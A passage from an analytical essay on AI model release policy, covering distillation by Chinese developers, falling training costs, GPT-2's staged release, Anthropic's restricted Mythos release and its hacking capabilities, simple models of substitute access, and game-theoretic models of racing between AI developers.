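Comparing companies in 2027 should show more clearly whether the main problem is the loss of rented chips or the loss of distillation. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If the main problem is chips, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the most. If it is distillation, all four should fall behind, while ByteDance, which had already stopped using it, should not fall further behind.

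## Would similar systems have been built anyway?

Withholding a model delays other developers only to the extent that they would have relied on its release. The delay may be many months for a developer that was waiting to copy the model, but there is none for a developer that was about to finish an equivalent. The main reason to expect short delays is that training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper each year, regardless of what any one developer releases.

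### Falling training costs

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to better chips and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months, at least in image recognition. Multiplying the two gives the yearly fall in cost:

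2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

The ImageNet cost fell slightly faster than this, by a factor of 3.8 a year. The cost of training language models seems to have fallen at a similar rate. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what the training had cost two years earlier, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first. The table illustrates both effects with made-up budgets and a hypothetical capability that initially costs $350 million, with the cost falling by a factor of 3.5 each year.

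| Year | Cost of the capability | Developer with $100 million | Developer with $10 million | Developer with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350 million | No | No | No |
| 1 | $100 million | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | $29 million | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | $8 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | $670,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | $54,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In year 3, when the medium-sized developer reaches the capability, the largest can afford 12 times as much training as the capability requires, so it will probably have moved on to something its smaller rivals can't do. The exception is a task on which performance can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else caught up.

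Withholding a finished model does nothing to stop this fall in costs, but withholding methods might, because better algorithms account for nearly three quarters of it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches each capability about 1.8 years after the leader when both algorithms and chips improve, but would take 6.6 years if only chips improved. Secrecy would add much less delay than this, since followers also invent algorithms and hire people from the leading companies. Even so, leading companies have begun to withhold more of their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

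### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the largest version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Many researchers objected. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that Zachary Lipton suggested withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. They explain that people who doubt the value of withholding expect another group to build and release the same thing if it is worth having. The usual reply is that a delay can still give people time to prepare defences. For this reason, computer security experts often keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it.

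In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, matching it in size. They had trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the weights of its largest model in November, 264 days after announcing it. People willing to use the graduates' version had to wait only about 190 days.

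Gokaslan and Cohen were deliberately copying GPT-2 and could read OpenAI's paper on how it worked, so their success doesn't tell us when a similar model would have appeared if OpenAI had said nothing. It does show that withholding the weights and data delays others by about six months when the method is public and training costs no more than a car. They had to collect their own training text because OpenAI had kept its dataset private too. Companies with more money had even less trouble. Nvidia announced that same month that it had trained a model of the same type with more than five times as many weights as GPT-2.

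### The unilateralist's curse

Someone else could have released a copy of GPT-2 even sooner. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had trained a model of that size and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he didn't want to undermine an early attempt at caution. His model was weaker than OpenAI's, but even if it had been just as good, his decision would have delayed public access by only about two months.

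The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous model, and each does it if they judge that it would do more good than harm. The decision then falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of it. Even if they all mean well, a larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly underestimated the danger. If each of n developers has a probability p of deciding to release, and they decide independently, then

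chance that at least one releases = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five developers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. In practice the chance should rise more slowly, because developers who share evidence will tend to agree more. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by going along with the majority. Leahy did something like this, but Gokaslan and Cohen thought releasing their model was better for research.

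The unilateralist's curse gives a cautious developer a reason to think that withholding a model is pointless, because another developer is likely to release a similar one. But if ten developers each release a model because they are sure one of the other nine will, their prediction comes true even if none of them wanted to go first. So whether others would have released a similar system anyway depends partly on how many of them reason this way, and an agreement or a law could change the answer.

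### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first.

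Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of its Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). One was available within about three weeks. On 30 April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Mythos had completed it in three, and no earlier model had completed it. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general release.

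OpenAI didn't have time to build GPT-5.5 in response to the Mythos announcement, so GPT-5.5 is a clear example of a comparable system that was coming anyway. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, every company near the frontier should have models with these skills at around the same time, whether or not it is trying to build them.

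But the two models were not quite equal. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. Both simulations used small networks with nobody defending them. Axios reported that OpenAI also restricted its model, putting strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and letting only vetted defenders use a version with fewer. A criminal with an ordinary account therefore gained less from GPT-5.5 than its test results suggest.

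| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected users | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI finds GPT-5.5 nearly as good at hacking | 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the similar Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3, well behind at hacking | 100 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens wider access for security professionals | 182 |
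| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights come out, ahead of Fable 5 on a general index | 211 |

Anthropic withheld the hacking skills for much longer than the rest of the model. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to mythos.one, an unofficial website about the Mythos models. Mythos 5, released at the same time, lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

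Hacking is also where Chinese models lagged most clearly that summer. Kimi K3 beat every American model at web design when it launched, but a week later British and American government testers scored it 32.2% overall for hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites the testers' conclusion that K3 was about six months behind at hacking.

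Copying could explain this pattern if American models refused to answer questions about hacking. Moonshot may also simply have focused on the skills that customers pay for. But Zhipu later reported that its open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it gave for Mythos 5. Noahpinion notes that this is only one measure of hacking ability. Finding flaws is similar to the code review that every programming model learns, so safeguards against hacking may do little to keep the flaw-finding part of hacking from spreading.

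In July a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have a model that matched Mythos by the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, ten months after the Mythos announcement. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether the Chinese government would let the developer release such a model. The China scholar Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for them. Those rules were mostly about political content, but the same officials could delay a model because of its hacking ability. China could therefore build a comparable model by the predicted dates, but people outside the developer might not be able to download it.

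### Who has to wait?

Restricting Mythos did not delay OpenAI, but it did prevent Chinese developers from training on the model's answers. It also delayed the help that small software companies outside the programme could get in finding their own flaws, and that amateur hackers could get in exploiting them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this observation into a mathematical model. It builds on Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's list of factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. These include whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. Commey asks how long attackers would take to get the knowledge, rather than whether they would, and asks the same about defenders.

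In the model, a developer withholds a system and each group looks for an adequate substitute. Every group has a constant rate λ of finding one, so

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

A group might build its own system, steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. If these routes are independent, their yearly rates add up to a total rate, λ, and the average wait for a system is 1/λ years. Suppose a criminal organisation has a rate of 0.5 a year from foreign releases, 0.3 from distillation and 0.15 from theft. The total is 0.95, so the average wait is just over a year. If the developer blocked distillation completely, the rate would fall to 0.65 and the average wait would grow to about 18 months.

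The same arithmetic shows how much one developer can delay the first release of a capability by holding back. If five companies are each working towards it at a rate of 0.2 a year, the first will release it after one year on average. If one of them decides never to release, the average wait grows by only three months. With two companies, each at a rate of 0.5, the same decision would add a whole year. A developer with few close rivals can therefore cause a far longer delay by withholding than one with many.

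Commey compares well-resourced adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, with ordinary defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. He assumes rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, respectively, which he offers as illustrations and has not measured. They give these results:

| Time since the developer withheld the model | Well-resourced adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
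|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

Releasing the model gives something new only to those who still lack a substitute. After a year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders still lack one, so if the model is equally useful to both, release adds more for the defenders. It adds most for people who have almost no other way to get a substitute, including the small hospital that can't afford a security team, but also the amateur criminal, whom Commey calls an opportunistic adversary.

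Whether release helps adversaries or defenders more depends on how quickly each group is assumed to find substitutes. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. Release can also help adversaries more when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

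Commey also considers giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did. This provides a real head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and have exclusive access for τ years, then

chance that protection comes first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With his baseline rates (μ = 2.5 for defenders and λ = 0.95 for adversaries), six months of early access gives a 60% chance and a year gives 70%, but more time cannot raise it above 72%. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, even a year gives only 11%. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the software's maintainers and says it has now been patched, but finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them would not help much.

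What a developer should do depends on more than these calculations. Commey also assigns values to the benefits of wide access, the harm done by opportunistic misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall a model, then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently restricted access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. He warns that these shares are not probabilities. When he lets the assumptions vary more widely, permanently restricted access comes out best almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

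Some of the model's simplifications matter a good deal for the question of whether others would build a system anyway. A constant rate means that a group is as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in any later month, given that it doesn't have one yet. In reality falling training costs should make substitutes easier to get over time. Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, everyone gained access on the same day, at least in principle. (Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small defenders own.)

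The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or inadequate. It leaves out any effect of one developer's release on how fast others develop their own systems, which may be the most important effect for companies close behind a leader.

### What if American companies waited longer?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. Chinese companies can learn from American models' answers (distillation), buy training data after its price has fallen and copy techniques that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It started from the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps, which was based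 on computing power.

It then considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what American companies can use to build models, for example by restricting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. This would shrink their lead, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. At 3.25 months per doubling, halving American companies' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months, from the 13 months estimated from computing power alone.

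In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but delay each release longer to test the model's safety. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true American lead, and possibly widen it, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of new models to copy.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work and when it would stop working. Suppose Chinese companies can match a model either 6.5 months after its release by following it, or 13.5 months after its completion by working alone, whichever comes first.

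| Months between completion and release | Chinese equivalent, months after completion | Chinese equivalent, months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

For up to seven months, each month that American companies wait to release a model delays the Chinese equivalent by a month, so the public gap between them stays the same. Beyond that, Chinese companies would do better to work alone, so further waiting would gain nothing and the released American models would lose their advantage over Chinese ones. In reality, companies would combine the two approaches, so the benefit of waiting would decline gradually. The calculation also depends heavily on the 13.5-month figure, which nobody has observed.

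One objection to ChinaTalk's estimate is that Chinese companies may owe their position to efficient engineering and would keep it without American models. ChinaTalk accepts that China has produced some legendary innovations, especially in efficiency, but says American innovations far outnumber them. Chinese innovations also help American companies, so they do less to close the gap than they would if China kept them secret.

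Another difficulty is that delaying releases would hinder only some of the ways in which Chinese companies benefit from American AI. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spying, researchers who return home, and the use of American models to speed up work. Later releases would postpone distillation and the use of new models to speed up work. They would also hurt the "transfer stations" that ChinaTalk describes, which resell access to Claude in China and sometimes sell customers' conversations as training data. But smuggling would continue, and spies would have more time to steal each model while it was still worth stealing.

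Even working alone, Chinese companies would still depend on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, mostly through rentals abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If the United States managed to stop such rentals, Chinese companies working alone would probably take longer than 13 or 14 months, and American companies could usefully hold back their models for longer.

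The benefit of waiting would be smaller if American companies could prevent distillation while selling access to their models. Their new safeguards may already prevent some of the distillation that delaying releases would prevent. If the safeguards hold, ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies gain from following will soon be too high.

Delays would also have to apply to every leading company. While Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, anyone with an account could query GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good. A six-month delay would keep new models from distillers only if OpenAI, Google and the other leaders all waited too, and each would have an incentive to release first. ChinaTalk therefore considers regulation that would delay releases by all American companies, so that the least cautious of them could not decide when to release.

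## Do releases strengthen or weaken the incentive to race?

A developer is racing when it gives up caution for speed because a rival may build a system first. A release can add to the pressure to race by bringing rivals closer to the leader. It can also reduce that pressure, because being ahead earns less money when a free model is nearly as good. Researchers have modeled both effects mathematically, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about what a release shares and what the winner gets.

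### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it would mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

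Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.6. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3, and the follower can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then have a 20% chance of success, worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because it gives a 50% chance of an outcome that the follower values at 0.4. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader took any more care, however, the follower would do better to overtake it. In general,

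leader's safety = lead in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Now suppose the leader publishes something that raises the follower's capability from 0.5 to 0.65. The lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The follower makes the race more dangerous by being close enough to try to overtake, even though it never does.

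The formula also shows how sharing might help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects. If a release halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader could be just as careful as before. This is conceivable between friendly laboratories but looks unlikely between American and Chinese companies, since American officials responded to DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 mostly with alarm.

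The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that teams choose their safety level only once. It also leaves out money, so it can't represent a release reducing what the winner earns.

### Room to pause

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) makes a similar argument without the mathematics. If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them, so more developers will be close to the frontier. Suppose that making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would have to let a less careful developer go ahead. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept a safety measure that makes the system run more slowly.

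A six-month pause would use up most or all of the leads measured in 2026. Some companies already say that competition keeps them from pausing. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories continued. But Anthropic's closest rivals also keep their best models closed, so the open release of models explains at most a small part of the decision.

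A narrower gap can also make the follower more willing to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that a moderately hostile state that trails the leader will not use such a technology unless it catches up. A release that helps it catch up would remove this restraint.

Bostrom thinks openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good. He doesn't conclude that openness is bad overall. He also doubts that it always speeds up research. Companies invest partly because they expect to be the only seller of a new product for a while, and a rule that forced them to share everything would remove some of that reward. They would still have other reasons to invest. Doing their own research teaches them to use other people's, and they may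 sell something, such as technical support, that becomes more valuable when the research is free. Bostrom therefore thinks a general rule requiring openness could speed up or slow down progress, but one developer's decision to publish more would probably speed it up.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

A release shows rivals how capable a developer is, even if it doesn't help them build anything. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their own surprise, that such knowledge can increase the danger. They compared races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none at all. The table gives the chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and the maximum shown. A higher maximum means capability matters more to the outcome and cutting corners matters less.

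| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, two strong teams with similar capabilities will cut corners as well, so this knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the first, second and fourth rows. It makes the race safer in the third row, because a team that can see it is well behind, and doesn't much mind losing, lets the leader take its time.

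Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that this model leaves nothing to luck, since the team with the higher score always wins. They replace that rule with

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead raises a team's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners helps a team less, so teams that know they are level become much more careful. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities keep taking risks in case they are behind.

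Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is another version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for a method that works. Scaling up a known kind of AI model would then be more decisive than looking for a new kind. But at a decisiveness of 6, a team that dropped all its precautions would have a 99.8% chance of beating an equally capable team that took every precaution. An AI company probably can't gain nearly that much by skipping safety work. If so, this model suggests that knowing rivals' capabilities does more good than harm.

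The paper's historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, which accurately showed the Americans how close their rival was, started another race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

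Visibility is also useful because it helps rivals keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only if the better of their models gets ahead of it. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and by 10% if they kept level with safety research. Both would then do better at the slower pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. But each might do better still by racing while the other held back. The companies always race when the danger is low and hold back without any agreement when it is high. In between, they may do either.

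Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models until release. A company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Withholding a model can therefore encourage racing, even though it keeps rivals from copying the model. A company could avoid encouraging a race by letting outsiders test its unreleased models and publish the scores, which would show how capable the models are without giving rivals weights or answers to copy.

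### What a free model does to prices

The main argument that releases weaken the incentive to race is that a free model limits what other developers can charge. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 a month to a user. If there is no alternative, its developer can charge up to $10. If a free model is worth $7 to the same user, the developer can charge at most $3, because otherwise the user would be better off with the free one. Over a year, the most the developer can earn from each user falls from $120 to $36. A training run that cost $50 per user would then lose money instead of making a profit.

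This reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to enter the market. For a company that already sells the $10 model and is considering a better one worth $12, the free model makes no difference. The upgrade would raise the maximum price by $2 either way, from $10 to $12 without the free model or from $3 to $5 with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gets a similar result in a different economic model, where open weights change the alternatives available to a provider's business customers but not the amount invested.

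The upgrade becomes less valuable if a better free model is coming. The table shows revenue per user over a year, first if the free model remains the one worth $7, then if one worth $11 replaces it after six months.

| | Free model stays at $7 | Free model improves to $11 after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its $10 model | $36 | $18 |
| Company upgrades to a $12 model | $60 | $36 |
| Gain from upgrading | $24 | $18 |

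If the upgrade costs $20 per user, it is profitable in the first case but not in the second, where a company that cares only about profit would stop improving its model.

The same table can support the opposite conclusion. Take a company that would rather not push capabilities further, needs $25 per user each year to stay in business, and could upgrade for $10. If the free model stays at $7, the company can keep its old model, earn $36 and survive. If the free model improves, the old model brings in only $18 and the company goes bankrupt, while upgrading leaves it with $26, just enough to survive. The improvement in the free model makes upgrading less profitable but necessary for survival. Companies with large debts or impatient investors may well be in this position.

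The calculation also assumes that each closed model has its market to itself. Two identical closed models would undercut each other until neither made a profit, whether or not a free one existed. But some models are better at programming and others at writing, so each developer has a partial monopoly over the users who want its model's strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers' models can converge in overall performance while keeping distinct strengths. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation, though a growing number of competitors near the frontier should also push prices down.

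More seriously, the example ignores that the free model reduces costs as well as prices. A newcomer that starts from downloaded weights can spend far less on training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. After the free release, a newcomer in the example can earn at most $36 per user, which would not repay a $50 training run but would repay a $20 one. In that case, the release would deter companies that train from scratch but attract those that adapt existing models.

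Some developers build models for reasons other than sales. A government that believes the first country with a large lead will gain a lasting military advantage won't be put off if free models push prices down. If it had thought its researchers too far behind to catch up, free weights that bring them close to the frontier could even lead it to start spending. Some companies want a strong model for prestige or to attract researchers, and AI founders tend to be unusually confident that their companies will succeed. Low prices might take years to discourage such companies, and in the meantime they would be trying to stay ahead of the free models.

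### How investors reacted

Share prices reflect how investors expect a release to affect companies' future profits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares market moves around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The table shows price changes from the close on the first day to the close on the last.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
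|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |

Broad stock indices fell by almost the same amount after the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors apparently concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote longer answers, so running a standard set of tests on it was only 29% cheaper. K3 mainly hurt companies selling similar models, such as Zhipu, which previously had the best open-weight model on a leading index of AI performance.

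The losses at Zhipu and MiniMax are consistent with the pricing argument, since a new substitute hurts the sellers of the closest products most. Alibaba also develops open-weight models but hardly lost anything, probably because it has many other businesses. Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. Companies with their own customers, data and computing capacity keep much of what they earn.

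These figures don't isolate the effect of the releases. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga chose the dates partly from market commentary, which placed the reaction to R1 several days after its release. When K3 launched, Moonshot had scheduled the release of its weights but had not yet released them, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor as much as to a free model.

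Companies' later actions are better evidence about racing than a few days of share prices. In the 18 months after R1, use of closed models kept growing and demand for AI chips did not fall. After K3, American companies quickly brought out new products, and Zhipu kept releasing models despite its losses. Competitors did not visibly build less after either release, even though their expected profits fell. Moonshot, which released K3, did very well from the launch and within days was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

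*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers many more releases, but uses bonds instead of shares. It tracks American government bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. The difference didn't depend noticeably on how good the models were or whether the open ones came from China.

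One possible explanation is that open models lead more companies to borrow to invest in their own systems, which would support the objection that free models attract newcomers. But yields also respond to expectations about economic growth and catastrophe, and Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. The sample is small, many of the periods overlap, and in some tests the rise in yields around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

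*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure around 29 major releases, including Llama 3 and R1. Investors therefore seem to see a typical release as good news for the AI industry, even if R1 and K3 were bad news for particular companies. The comparison mixes open and closed releases, so it can't show whether free models make the industry less attractive.

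### Sharing one result or every result

A more optimistic conclusion about openness comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model follows three companies from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that goes faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each company agrees to another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

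hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the prize. With three companies, a waiting cost of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a prize share of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule that set the same speed for all three would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, because no company could gain on the others and the speed would reflect the danger to all of them.

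Full openness would weaken the incentive to race. If every company published every finding immediately, none could get ahead by doing research. Each company's research would also move all of them closer to danger, so each would have the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
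| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or every finding published at once | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then chose κ so that the companies would race at that speed. Under the common rule, they would use only 0.06% of their computing power to make models more capable, which is hard to imagine any real company doing.

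Armstrong and colleagues find that two teams are in the most danger when their capabilities are equal. Gan's model reaches a different result because its teams can't keep advances secret. Any new advance immediately belongs to both, so neither can get ahead, whereas in the older model either of two equal teams can still win by cutting corners. Actual releases are much closer to the older model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights when the model was finished and kept its work on K3.1 Pro to itself until that was ready too. Such a release narrows the gap between existing models but leaves companies free to compete to build the next one.

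Gan accepts that real releases fall short of his ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever domestic companies publish. Still, if a head start were only half as useful for winning the prize, the three companies would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Releases that let followers catch up sooner might have this effect, because the leading company would have less time to attract customers.

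Releases could cancel out this benefit by adding competitors. In Gan's main calculation, two companies take 28 months, three take 18 and four take 15. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar finding by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, that each company shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of companies grows. In both models, though, every company has a real chance of coming first. A newcomer like Reflection AI, which trains its own large models, might add to the pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI to build the next frontier model, but a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model for lawyers adds little.

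### Being first to release

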